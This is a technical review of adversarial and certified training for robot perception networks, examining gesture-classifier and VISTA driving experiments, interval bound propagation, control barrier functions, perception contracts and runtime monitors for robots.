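Researchers have to let an adversarially trained network control a robot to find out how much the training hurts the robot's performance. Lechner and colleagues did this in 2021 with a carrier robot, and a follow-up by Lechner, Amini and colleagues added closed-loop driving in simulation. Both studies concluded that adversarial training does robots more harm than good. The driving results support this conclusion fairly well, at least for small networks. The gesture results are weaker evidence, and the largest classifier in the follow-up is a partial counterexample.

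### A robot controlled by gestures

The gesture-controlled robot in the 2021 study follows its operator at a distance of about a metre while it is switched on. A ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, sorts the camera images into "enable", "disable" and "idle", which means no command. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned its last few layers on 1,825 images, separately with attack budgets of 0, 1 and 2 colour steps, using the single-step attack FGSM. They tested each network on the physical robot in seven scenarios, including one where the operator wore a surgical mask, one where the camera faced direct sunlight and one where the operator called the robot out of a garage. They counted only the misread gestures that switched the robot on or off without a command.

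| | Budget 0 (standard training) | Budget 1 | Budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images, altered within the budget | 99.7% | 52.0% | 32.5% |
| Accuracy on unaltered validation images | 98.4% | 92.8% | 71.9% |
| Harmful misreadings in seven scenarios | 2 | 2 | 18 |

At a budget of 1, the network lost 5.6 percentage points of clean accuracy and the robot made two harmful errors, no more than before. At a budget of 2, it made 18, with at least one in every scenario. The first comparison is weak because a count of two is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per round of tests. The increase to 18 is much too large to be chance if the misreadings were independent. However, the count combines accidental starts and accidental stops, and an accidental start near a person is much more dangerous, so the count measures how unreliable the robot was more than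 how dangerous it was.

Lechner and colleagues concluded from the spread of errors over all seven scenarios that adversarial training had caused isolated, or transient, errors. A count per scenario can't establish this, because a network that gets 28% of clean validation images wrong could produce the same spread with errors that last for many frames.

The biggest problem for the study's conclusion is the network's 32.5% accuracy on altered training images. With three classes, that is no better than guessing, and always outputting "idle" would have been right on about 45% of the dataset. Training at a budget of 2 therefore never produced a robust network, even on the images it trained on. The robot test compared a good classifier with a failed training run, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by making a network robust when the training works. A likely cause is that only the last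 few layers could change. The earlier layers came from standard training, so small pixel changes can still alter the features they pass on.

*Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) also bases the claim in its title on tests of a laser-guided controller trained to satisfy safety constraints. However, those tests did not involve a camera, and they used a different training method.

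### Driving in VISTA

Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested 456 networks on three tasks to see whether newer methods had changed the earlier conclusion. In the driving task, a network estimates the curvature of the road ahead from a colour image of 160 by 48 pixels. The training data came from a person driving round a test track in summer and winter. Each network then steered a car in closed loop in the VISTA simulator.

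The baseline was a convolutional network with 440,000 parameters. The study compared it with several alternatives:

- an enlarged convolutional network with 7.7 million parameters
- the baseline with SiLU, a smoother activation function than the usual one
- the baseline with five times the weight decay, which is a penalty on large weights
- the baseline trained with adversarial weight perturbation (AWP)
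- a small vision transformer with 2.0 million parameters

Training used I-FGSM attacks with budgets from 0 to 8 colour steps. Each combination of network and budget drove 100 runs in each of the summer, winter, autumn and night conditions. The summer and winter test recordings were separate from the training recordings, and the training data contained no autumn or night driving. A run counted as a crash if the car left the road. The camera images were not attacked during the runs.

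In summer and winter, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs without a crash. At the larger budgets, no network drove safely. The enlarged network and the vision transformer performed best under heavy adversarial training. The transformer has about a quarter of the enlarged network's parameters, so size alone doesn't explain this. Extra weight decay helped only at small budgets. The networks with SiLU drove worse, although earlier image-classification work had found that smooth activations improve robustness at about the same clean accuracy.

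Results were even worse in autumn and at night. Adversarial training harmed every network in these conditions, most of all in autumn, and no adversarially trained network could handle them. Standard training gave the best driving across all four conditions. This is the most important result in either study because cars encounter this kind of shift every year. It also agrees with the tests on corrupted photographs, where adversarially trained networks usually lost accuracy.

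The cause of the crashes is less clear. The networks received images rescaled to the same mean and contrast, which cancels any uniform darkening or fading. The night-time crashes therefore probably came from changes that rescaling does not remove, such as uneven light from headlights. In the steering example above, an adversarially trained network that relies on a faint cue steers too weakly and lets the car drift out of its lane. That would fit the VISTA results, but crash counts do not show whether a car drifted off in a bend or swerved.

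Two hundred runs without a crash show, with 95% confidence, only that the crash rate is below about 1.5% per run, so "flawless" driving here falls far short of the standard for a real car. The study trained each gesture classifier five times and sometimes got very different results, but it doesn't describe repeated training of the driving networks. A few unlucky training runs are unlikely to explain the overall pattern across architectures and budgets, but they might explain the ranking of the architectures.

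The networks were also small. By Bubeck and Sellke's estimate, 7.7 million parameters can smoothly fit only about 330 images if all 23,040 pixel values count as dimensions, or about 33,000 if the effective dimension is a hundredth of that. The driving experiment therefore shows that a larger network helps, but not whether a much larger one would remove the problem.

### Larger gesture classifiers

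The follow-up tested much larger networks on the gesture task, but only on still images. Lechner, Amini and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of three ResNets and three vision transformers on the gesture dataset. They measured robust accuracy on its validation images, using I-FGSM with a budget of 8. For clean accuracy they collected 459 new images meant to resemble real use of the robot. The table gives the average over five training runs, with the standard deviation for clean accuracy.

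| Network | Training | Clean accuracy, new images | Robust accuracy, validation images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small (22 million parameters) | standard | 94.1% ± 2.1 | 0.8% |
| ResNet50 (24 million) | standard | 93.5% ± 3.8 | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | budget 2 | 76.0% ± 2.5 | 55.3% |
| ResNet50 | budget 8 | 51.8% ± 6.6 | 60.7% |
| ViT-Large (304 million) | standard | 85.9% ± 2.5 | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | budget 2 | 89.6% ± 3.2 | 67.1% |
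| ViT-Large | budget 8 | 47.2% ± 9.8 | 58.0% |
| ViT-Large | budget 8 with AWP | 88.9% ± 3.1 | 89.7% |

Adversarial training with AWP raised the largest transformer's robust accuracy from 20.8% to 89.7% without reducing its clean accuracy. Clean accuracy averaged 3 points higher than with standard training, though a difference of that size could easily come from the random seeds. One possible explanation is that the network, which has 304 million parameters, overfits about 1,800 images under standard training, and adversarial training reduces the overfitting.

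An engineer choosing a classifier would compare this network with the best standard one, ViT-Small. In that comparison, adversarial training does lower clean accuracy by 5.2 points, about three times the standard error over the training runs, but it raises robust accuracy from 0.8% to 89.7%. The paper's abstract says the harm from lost accuracy is ten times the benefit from robustness, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The claim makes more sense as a comparison with the gains from the newer methods, which the paper describes as mostly in single digits.

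The gain from AWP was also inconsistent. At a budget of 8, it raised ViT-Large's clean accuracy by 42 points but lowered ResNet50's by 10. Some networks hardly learned the task. A classifier that always predicts "idle" would score about 41% on the new images and 45% on the original dataset, regardless of the attack. ResNet101 at budgets of 4 and 8 scored between 41% and 42% on the new images and about 44% under attack, with almost no variation between runs. Its apparent robustness very likely comes from predicting the same class every time, as the small networks of Mądry and colleagues did.

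### Is adversarial training "not ready for robot learning"?

Instead of testing ViT-Large on the robot, Lechner, Amini and colleagues used clean accuracy as a stand-in for the robot's performance. They inferred from the 2021 robot tests that a gesture classifier needs a validation accuracy above 90%. But in those tests a network with 92.8% accuracy worked about as well as the standard one and a network with 71.9% did not, so the requirement could lie anywhere between the two. In the follow-up, they treat 80% as acceptable when discussing the new images. With AWP, ViT-Large scores just under 90% and well above 80%.

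The accuracy a robot needs also depends on the software that uses the classifier's output. Suppose a robot reads ten images per second and changes mode only after five wrong readings in a row. If errors were independent, a network with 94.1% accuracy would trigger a false switch about once in 40 hours, and one with 88.9% accuracy about once in two hours. Both figures are too optimistic, because neighbouring frames look alike and real errors therefore tend to come in runs. A five-point difference in accuracy can matter a lot or hardly at all, and measuring its effect would require a test on the robot.

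The small dataset is another reason for caution. Adversarial training requires the network to be correct throughout a neighbourhood of each image, which is harder to learn from 1,800 images than from a million. The robust accuracies in the table also come from the original dataset, so they do not measure how well the networks resist attacks on the new images, where even clean accuracy is often lower.

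A weak training attack may have reduced the benefit further. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (2020) compared five attacks on three steering networks. Iterated FGSM was the weakest, with a success rate of at most 59.2%, while the other four reached high rates on all three networks. On one road image, the attack changed the steering output by only 0.07 despite large visible distortion, and a successful attack required a change of 0.3. Training against a stronger attack might have made the VISTA networks more robust, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the crashes, which happened without any attack.

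The lack of attacks in the driving runs matters more. The VISTA experiment measured what adversarial training costs in normal driving, but not how many crashes it would prevent under attack. Let Δc be the increase in the crash rate on normal runs and Δa the decrease on attacked runs. If a share q of all runs is under attack, adversarial training lowers the total number of crashes only when

q · Δa > (1 − q) · Δc, which means q > Δc / (Δc + Δa)

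Suppose adversarial training raises the crash rate without an attack from 0% to 10% and lowers the rate under attack from 80% to 30%. It then reduces the overall crash rate only if more than one run in six is under attack. If the crash rate without an attack instead rises by just 0.1 percentage points, that threshold falls to about 0.2% of runs.

For a robot that nobody is likely to attack, q is close to zero and the missing test hardly matters. In that case, the VISTA networks with large training budgets were worse. For a robot with a determined attacker, the two studies don't settle the question. "Not ready" is therefore a fair description of small steering networks in ordinary use, but the same conclusion doesn't follow for large pretrained classifiers, which may lose little clean accuracy.

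### What attacks do to moving robots

Attacks can ruin the behaviour of robots with standard training. In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) attacked five kinds of imitation-learned robot arm policy, ranging from plain behaviour cloning to diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise. When the attacker had full access to the network, average task success fell by at least 65%. Attacks developed on one network and transferred to another were sometimes just as damaging, reducing success by up to 88% on lifting a block, 99% on moving a can and 100% on placing a square nut. Δa could therefore be large if adversarial training worked well in closed loop, but these policies were undefended, so the results don't show how much of the lost success adversarial training would recover.

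Fooling the perception network doesn't always cause a crash, however. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined attacks that hide a pedestrian from a car's object detector. An existing attack designed for the detector alone led to a collision in about 47% of runs, while a version designed for the whole driving system did so in about 82%. A detector's robust accuracy against the first kind of attack would therefore overstate the car's safety against the second.

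Researchers can avoid this problem by running the attack on the moving robot. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (October 2026) does this for robot navigation. It searches for changes to a few pixels that can be applied unchanged to many camera images, then checks whether they cause failures in a simulator and on a physical robot. Running this kind of test on networks with and without adversarial training would supply the half of the comparison that VISTA lacks.

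### Tests with better results

Adversarially trained networks have done better in some closed-loop tests. Camara (2022), in a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, trained steering networks with and without FGSM images and ran them on a physical model car at 20 frames per second. Camara reported that the adversarially trained networks drove better in lighting that was absent from the training data, which is the opposite of the VISTA result at night.

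The difference may lie in how the two projects used the altered images. Camara hypothesized that adding adversarial images to the training set would help, while the VISTA networks trained on the usual adversarial objective, which replaces each image with its worst-case version. When the originals stay in the training set, the network can still use their faint cues. Camara's test used a small car on a simple platform, so it is modest evidence against a result that held for every architecture in VISTA. But it was a physical test under natural shift, and it shows that the harm does not always occur.

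Adversarial training may also help larger driving systems. In the CARLA driving simulator, it made an end-to-end system with linked perception, prediction and planning tasks more resilient, even to natural corruption. In *AutoJoin*, Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022) trained steering networks to remove disturbances from images while predicting the steering angle. The networks performed better on both clean and disturbed images, but they were tested on image sets rather than in driving runs, and the training disturbances did not come from a gradient-based attack.

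Adversarial training shows its clearest benefits in robots that do not steer from camera images. *Meta Policy Switching for Secure UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Airspace* (2025) used 50-step PGD to attack the position and velocity data that a drone uses to avoid moving obstacles. Adversarial training improved collision safety, and the number of conflicts with obstacles varied less than it did under a method that switched between policies. The switching method did marginally better overall and earned higher rewards, which suggests that the adversarially trained drones flew less efficient paths.

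*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) applied the same idea to the balance of a four-legged robot. The initial controller had trained only with pushes from roughly the front and back, and it fell over when pushed from the side. An adversary first exposed a weakness to leftward pushes. After fine-tuning fixed this, a second adversary exposed the same weakness to rightward pushes, which a second round of fine-tuning also fixed. These attacks were physical events that the robot could plausibly meet. The attacks in *CAT* (2023) are also plausible physical events, as its "closed-loop adversarial training" refers to dangerous manoeuvres by other cars.

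There are two likely reasons why adversarial training works better for these robots than for the VISTA networks. The first is how they learn. The drone policies were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a policy acts and receives a reward based on the results, so training penalized disturbances according to their effect on the whole run. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) takes the same approach to a car's left turn across oncoming traffic, alternating between training the driving policy and training an adversary so that the policy does not adapt to one fixed kind of attack. The VISTA networks were trained to limit the error on single images, and that objective does not distinguish an error that the car can correct from one that takes it off the road.

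The second reason is that caution makes a drone safer but can make a car less safe. If an obstacle's reported position is unreliable, the drone can keep further away, which takes longer but is safe. A steering network that can't rely on a faint road edge reduces its error under attack by steering less, which takes the car off the road in a bend.

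## Certified training and controllers that allow for perception errors

Adversarial training searches for damaging inputs, so it can't prove that none remain. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight on which PGD found no successful attack in 200 steps with ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same size limit that made the network output "two".

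Certified training replaces adversarial training's search for harmful inputs with a calculation that covers every input in a set, so engineers can prove a property of the network's output. Other methods leave the network unchanged and design the controller to allow for its errors. Both approaches can give guarantees that adversarial training lacks, but only under conditions that a moving robot may not meet.

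### Safety-domain training

Lechner and colleagues used a form of certified training in their 2021 study. A safety domain is a declared set D of inputs for which only certain outputs z are acceptable. For example, D might contain every laser scan with an obstacle within 20 cm of the robot's front, and z might be any command except driving forward. With n training examples and k safety domains, the training objective is

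min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + λ · (1/k) Σⱼ max over x ∈ Dⱼ of L(zⱼ, f(x))

The first term is the standard loss. The second is the worst loss within each domain, averaged over the domains. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts, so λ = 0 gives standard training. Adversarial training is the special case in which each domain contains the images within ε of one training image and the first term is absent. A safety domain can be much larger than an attack budget and can include inputs that nobody has recorded.

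To get a proof, training must minimize an upper bound on this maximum instead of an estimate from PGD. Lechner and colleagues set a threshold δ for this bound, low enough to rule out unacceptable outputs. For example, with cross-entropy loss and a single acceptable class, a loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 gives that class a probability above one half, which makes it more probable than any other class.

The published algorithm has a small mistake in its loop condition. Training continues only while the minimum number of epochs has not passed *and* the bound is above δ, so it can stop at the minimum with the bound still too high and therefore without a proof. Changing "and" to "or" fixes this.

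### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation computes the upper bound by passing a range of values through the network one layer at a time. Suppose every input to a layer lies within a radius r of a midpoint μ. If the layer computes Wz + b, its outputs lie within a radius |W|r of the midpoint Wμ + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU (which replaces negative values with zero), maps the ends of each interval to the ends of the new one. The calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

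A small example shows how this works and why the bound can be loose. A robot has a front distance reading x₁ and a side reading x₂, both in metres. Two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₂), and the robot drives forward if the first value minus the second minus 0.5 is positive. The safety domain contains all inputs with x₁ between 0 and 0.2 and x₂ between 0 and 3.

| Quantity | Midpoint | Radius | Interval |
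|---|---|---|---|
| Front reading x₁ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Side reading x₂ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| First neuron | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 to 3.2 |
| Second neuron | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 to 3 |
| Forward score | −0.4 | 3.1 | −3.5 to 2.7 |

The upper bound of 2.7 is positive, so the calculation fails to prove that the robot stays put. But the side reading cancels, leaving a score of x₁ − 0.5, which is never above −0.3 in the domain. The bound is loose because it treats the two neurons as independent, which allows the impossible combination of a 3 m side reading in the first neuron and a 0 m side reading in the second.

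If the first neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and the output ignores the second, the robot behaves exactly as before, but the upper bound becomes −0.3 and the proof succeeds. Training on the bound pushes the network's weights towards such solutions. Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt well to the bound if training starts with the ordinary loss and a budget of zero, then gradually increases the budget and the weight given to the worst-case loss.

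Certifying images was still difficult. Their best CIFAR-10 network was provably correct on about 32% of test images at a budget of 8 colour steps. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, the figure was about 6% at a budget of one step. A laser scan with a few hundred distances is much easier to certify.

### The theorem on where errors occur

Lechner and colleagues also give a theorem about the errors of a network trained in this way. If D is now the union of all the safety domains, the theorem states that

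E[L | x ∈ D] ≤ E[L | x ∉ D]

so the average loss is at least as high outside the protected inputs as inside them. They conclude that safety-domain training tends to cause conditional errors, the type that affects one region of the inputs.

The loss is at most δ everywhere inside D because the bound was at or below δ when training stopped. Outside D, the proof assumes that the network does no better on new data than on its training data, and that its training loss is at least δ.

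This last step requires the ordinary data loss alone to be at least δ. The theorem's stated condition is weaker because it applies to the total training loss, which includes the safety term. Suppose δ = 0.05 and λ = 1, and the loss is 0.04 everywhere inside D and 0.02 everywhere outside. The total training loss is then at least 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06, which meets the stated condition, but the errors are larger inside D than outside, so the theorem as stated is false. It becomes true under the stronger condition, because if the loss averages at least δ over all inputs and at most δ inside D, it must average at least δ outside.

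The corrected theorem is still not very informative. It essentially states that if training pushes the loss inside D below the network's loss on ordinary data, the loss will be lower inside D than outside. It compares two regions for one network, not safety-domain training with standard training. A network could satisfy the theorem and still make fewer errors than a standard network in both regions.

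Lechner and colleagues also argue that the additional errors should lie near the edges of the safety domains, although the inequality in their formal statement is reversed. Their argument assumes that training on one input hardly affects the output on distant inputs, which is doubtful for a neural network because it uses the same weights for all inputs. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether safety-domain training makes a robot perform worse.

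### The laser-guided follower

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on the gesture-controlled robot's second network, which steers the robot as it follows its operator. This network maps a scan of 541 laser distances to one of seven commands: stay, three forward commands (straight, left and right) and three backward ones. The safety domains forbid the forward commands when something is close along any of about 240 neighbouring rays. The table gives the three levels of strictness and the results in seven test scenarios on the physical robot.

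| Training | Scans in the safety domains | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | three neighbouring rays at most 0.2 m, all others at most 3 m | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | one ray at most 0.2 m, all others at most 3 m | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | one ray at most 0.2 m, all others at most 4 m | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

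The standard network passed every scenario, but Lechner and colleagues could alter a scan so that the network output "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The certified networks were immune to this attack. At level 1 the robot failed to get around boxes or along a narrow hallway, and at level 2 it also failed to get through a gate. It was driving forward in all these failures, which fits the prediction that errors occur near the edges of the safety domains.

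Each scenario has only one result, so the difference between seven passes and five could be chance. However, every scenario that failed at one level also failed at the stricter levels, which makes chance less likely. A pass meant that the robot manoeuvred correctly throughout, so a robot that didn't enter a hallway when it should have would fail without being dangerous. The study doesn't report how many of the failures were collisions.

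The level 3 network very likely met its specification by never commanding forward motion, which would leave the robot unable to follow anyone. The seven commands are equally common in the dataset, so a network that never commands forward motion but gets all the other commands right would score 4/7, or 57.1%. The level 3 network scored 57.3% on its training scans.

Loose interval bounds are a more likely cause of this than the specification, and the bounds get looser as the range of the other 540 readings grows. The specification doesn't require this effect, because a rule that forbids forward commands whenever a protected ray reads 0.2 m or less would satisfy level 3 without changing the commands for any other scan.

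To test whether larger networks would help, Lechner, Amini and colleagues later widened the network from 360,000 to as many as 5.7 million parameters, with five training runs for each setting. The widest network averaged 78.7% validation accuracy at safety level 1, 78.5% at level 2 and only 53.9% at level 3, compared with 85.2% under standard training. More weight decay made the certified networks worse. The smooth activation SiLU was incompatible with the bounds because it decreases over part of its input range. ELU, another smooth activation, gave about 53% at every safety level, which suggests that those networks had also stopped driving forward.

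None of the certified networks averaged above 80%, which Lechner, Amini and colleagues treat as the minimum for acceptable behaviour. As with the gesture classifiers, the 2021 robot tests don't establish the exact minimum, which could lie anywhere between 76.8% and 84.7%. The widest networks at levels 1 and 2 fall inside that range, but the follow-up didn't run them on the robot.

### What the proof covers

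If the bound is low enough, the proof guarantees that the network won't output a forward command for any scan in the safety domains. This holds in any building and under any attack that keeps the scan within those domains, because the proof doesn't depend on recorded data. The 2023 paper describes the networks as having formal guarantees "of never crashing the robot into an obstacle", but the proof doesn't establish this, for several reasons.

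The domains leave out many dangerous scans. At levels 1 and 2, all the other rays must read 3 m or less. If the robot stands 10 cm from a box in a large room and even one ray reaches a wall 5 m away, the scan is outside the set, unless the software caps the readings. The scanner measures distances in a single plane, so it can also miss a tabletop above that plane. The domains also allow backward commands regardless of what is behind the robot.

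A correct command may also come too late. Suppose the robot takes 0.1 s to react and brakes at 2 m/s². From 0.5 m/s it stops within about 11 cm, but from 1 m/s it needs 35 cm, so at that speed a ban on driving forward within 20 cm of an obstacle wouldn't prevent a collision. A proof about collisions would have to include the robot's speed, delay and braking.

This guarantee also doesn't require certified training. A few lines of code could check the protected rays and replace any forward command with "stay" when one of them reads 0.2 m or less. The network could keep its standard training and its behaviour on all other scans. Lechner and colleagues didn't test this. The check works for a laser scan because the input contains the distances. No comparable rule exists for a camera, since nobody can write down the set of all images, in every light, that contain an obstacle 20 cm away.

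### Passing an error bound to the controller

For cameras, engineers can instead bound the perception error and design the controller to tolerate it. In the lane-keeping example with a sideways push of 0.05 m per step, suppose the perception error is never larger than ρ. A car that starts within ρ + 0.25 m of the lane centre then always stays within that distance, because

0.8(ρ + 0.25) + 0.2ρ + 0.05 = ρ + 0.25

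The car has 0.85 m to spare on each side, so it stays in its lane if ρ is at most 0.6 m, whatever the sign and timing of the errors.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this idea to more complicated robots. A control barrier function h assigns a number to each state x of the robot, at least zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Let A(x) be the rate at which h changes if the controller does nothing, and B(x)u the change caused by an action u. The robot stays safe if the controller always chooses an action for which

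A(x) + B(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the robot gets to the edge of the safe set, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

The controller only has an estimate x̂ of the state, which may be wrong by up to ρ. Dean and colleagues therefore tighten the condition:

A(x̂) + B(x̂)u − ρ(K₁ + K₂ + K₃‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

K₁, K₂ and K₃ are the most that A, α(h) and B can change per unit change in the state. The robot provably stays in the safe set if the controller always meets this condition and the error bound holds. The term with ‖u‖ penalizes large actions, whose effects are hard to predict when the state is uncertain.

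For example, a robot approaches a wall at speed u and must stay at least 0.2 m away. With h equal to the distance minus 0.2 and α(h) = h, the condition reduces to

u ≤ d̂ − 0.2 − ρ

where d̂ is the estimated distance in metres and u is in metres per second. At an estimated distance of 1 m, the robot may drive at 0.8 m/s with perfect perception and at 0.5 m/s if ρ is 0.3 m. If ρ is 0.8 m, it has to stop. A loose bound therefore costs performance, and in some systems it leaves no permitted action at all. Engineers often deal with this by letting the controller break the condition at a high penalty, but the proof doesn't cover those moments.

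*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses an error bound that varies with the robot's position. A pretrained image network and a learned projection reduce each camera image to a few numbers. Engineers compare these numbers with the values expected from the robot's true state, and fit the bound as a curve above nearly all of the differences. The controller plans a path and its feedback rules together so that the robot stays away from obstacles under any error within the bound. It can also plan around places where perception is poor. In a simulated car park where part of the overhead camera's view was almost completely blocked, the planned path avoided the blocked area.

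The guarantee holds only if disturbances to the motion, the error of the simplified motion model and the perception error all stay within their bounds. In 750 simulated car runs, 1.6% broke a constraint, for example by hitting another car. The rate was 6.5% for a controller that assumed perfect perception when planning, and 55.9% for one that left no margin for errors.

If all the conditions had held, there would have been no violations. The perception bound is the condition most likely to have failed, since it held at only 99% of 500 test states with 500 or more calibration images, and at 91.4% with 50. Over the 30 steps of a run, a 99% bound would fail at least once in about 26% of runs if failures were independent. Most failures evidently used up only part of the margin. On a physical TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, all three runs were safe, but a robot that crashed half the time would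 also complete three runs safely one time in eight.

### Perception contracts and corrected outputs

A perception contract is a more flexible kind of error bound that specifies, for every state x, a set M(x) of outputs the perception network may produce. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines two conditions for it. Conformance means that the network's output lies in M(x) for every state x in a chosen safe set R and every environment in a declared range. Correctness means that the controller keeps the robot in R whichever output in M(x) it receives. Together they guarantee safety. Engineers can prove correctness by analysing the controller and the robot's motion, but they usually have to check conformance on data.

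A contract specifies which perception outputs are possible for a known state, but a car on the road has only the output. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse the contract to estimate all the states that could have produced the current output. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. For example, if perception estimates a gap of 20 m to the car ahead, and errors in fog mean the true gap could be from 12 to 22 m, the controller brakes as it would for 12 m.

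They tested this in the CARLA driving simulator on three roads, in six kinds of weather and with three steering controllers, for a total of 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With an object detector and a lane detector, it was safe in only nine, all in clear weather. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and increased driving time by an average of 2.8%. It didn't require retraining either detector, but it did need about 5,000 examples of their outputs paired with the true states.

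Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to broken conformance. The estimated set of states contained the true state in only 91.2% of test cases. The choice of controller evidently mattered too, since with the same detectors, nine of these failures occurred with one steering controller, three with another and none with the third.

The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in a riskier state is safe in a less risky one. This makes sense for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 12 m also brakes hard enough for a gap of 22 m. It is doubtful for steering, because if the car could be near either edge of its lane, steering away from the left edge may take it over the right one.

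### Monitors and fallbacks

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the robot is about to fail and can warn an operator or hand control to a fallback. It doesn't need a model of the robot's motion, so it is attractive for VLAs and other large networks that produce no position estimate.

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) presents a monitor for OpenVLA, a VLA with 7 billion parameters, that applies a linear classifier to the network's internal activations. On simulated tabletop tasks, a black rectangle over part of the image reduced success from 57% to 17%. Within the failed runs, the monitor scored a step shortly before failure higher than an earlier step 97% of the time, where chance is 50%. This fell to 69% when the image shifted around instead.

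Even the 97% is optimistic, because the runs used for fitting and testing had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. The monitor also raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run on unaltered images. Some of these may have been justified, since 43% of those runs failed, but a robot that stopped at every warning would get little done. Mahato and Ren didn't test whether acting on the warnings prevents failures.

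*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) tests a fallback for a robot arm. Before the arm carries out each action, a monitor estimates the risk of a future safety violation and how uncertain that estimate is, based on how much training data supports it. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over. The arm learned to insert a USB connector by trial and error in three-hour sessions. Unsafe events included excessive force and entry into a forbidden area. Sessions averaged 56 unsafe events without a monitor, 32 when the monitor used only the estimated risk, and 15 when it also used the uncertainty. The arm also learned the task better with the full monitor, reaching 83% success compared with 71% without a monitor.

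This is good evidence that a monitor can make a physical robot safer, although it comes from only three sessions per method and there is no formal guarantee. The monitor also required a reasonably safe recovery policy. An arm can usually back away from a socket, but a car in a bend or a drone in flight may have no equally safe fallback.

### Error bounds under distribution shift

Calibrated error bounds are least reliable under distribution shift, when they matter most. Dean and colleagues assume that the image depends only on the robot's state. But the same position produces a different image at night, so a bound measured in daylight may no longer hold. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is most reliable near its calibration data. They recommend recalibrating it in a new environment, which takes far fewer images than retraining the perception network. But someone has to notice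 that the environment has changed and collect images with known positions before the robot can rely on the new bound.

A monitor might detect the change, but distribution shift degrades monitors too. When the scene contained new objects and cable layouts, Shithil and Liu's monitor detected 57% of unsafe runs, down from 82%. The share of safe runs that it correctly did not flag rose from 86% to 91%, so the monitor mostly became less sensitive, which is more dangerous than becoming more sensitive.

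Perception contracts at least require engineers to declare which conditions they cover. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) uses contracts to find the conditions under which a vision-based aircraft can land safely and a drone can fly through a series of gates. The analysis can also identify conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a low sun, so an operator could avoid landing in them. A contract that covers a wider range of conditions applies more often, but it must also allow for larger perception errors, and eventually no controller can tolerate them.

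Robust training could help by reducing those errors. In the lane example, a network with a largest error of 0.5 m can guarantee that the car stays in its lane, but one with a largest error of 0.7 m can't, even if its average error is lower (0.1 m rather than 0.2 m). An engineer using this kind of controller should therefore accept a somewhat higher average error if that reduces the largest error across the declared conditions. Dean and colleagues similarly use the error that the controller can tolerate to decide how to sample training data for the perception network.

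## Training on simulated weather, corruptions and random appearance

Fog changes most pixels by far more than 8 colour steps, so pixel-level adversarial training doesn't cover it. Raising the limit on pixel changes enough to include fog wouldn't help, because an attacker could then erase the road or paint a different one. Other methods instead train on changes that a robot is likely to meet, such as rain, glare, blur or unfamiliar textures.

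*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) represents such a change as a function G(x, δ), called a model of natural variation, that turns an image x into another image of the same scene. The parameter δ might set how much snow falls or how bright the sun is. Small pixel changes are the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ, where δ has one number per pixel value (23,040 for the driving images in the VISTA tests). A rotation needs only one number, and the paper's learned weather models use two to eight. Weather can therefore change an image much more than a pixel attack can, but in far fewer directions. A faint cue that the weather doesn't change stays useful, which may be why this kind of training usually reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does.

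### Average loss, worst loss and loss on nearly all changes

Once engineers have chosen G and a distribution for δ, they still have to decide how to combine the losses on different versions of an image. Three objectives are common:

- average loss: min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ E_δ [L(yᵢ, f(G(xᵢ, δ)))]
- worst loss: min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ max over δ of L(yᵢ, f(G(xᵢ, δ)))
- loss on nearly all changes: min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ tᵢ, where tᵢ is the smallest number that the loss on image i exceeds for at most a share ρ of the changes

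*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) proposed the objective with ρ because worst-case training can greatly reduce ordinary accuracy in order to handle a few extreme changes. When ρ = 0, the objective is essentially the worst loss. The threshold tᵢ is hard to minimize directly, so the paper's algorithm minimizes the average loss over the worst share ρ of changes, which is never smaller than tᵢ. On three small image-classification datasets, the algorithm balanced average and worst-case performance with much less computation than adversarial training.

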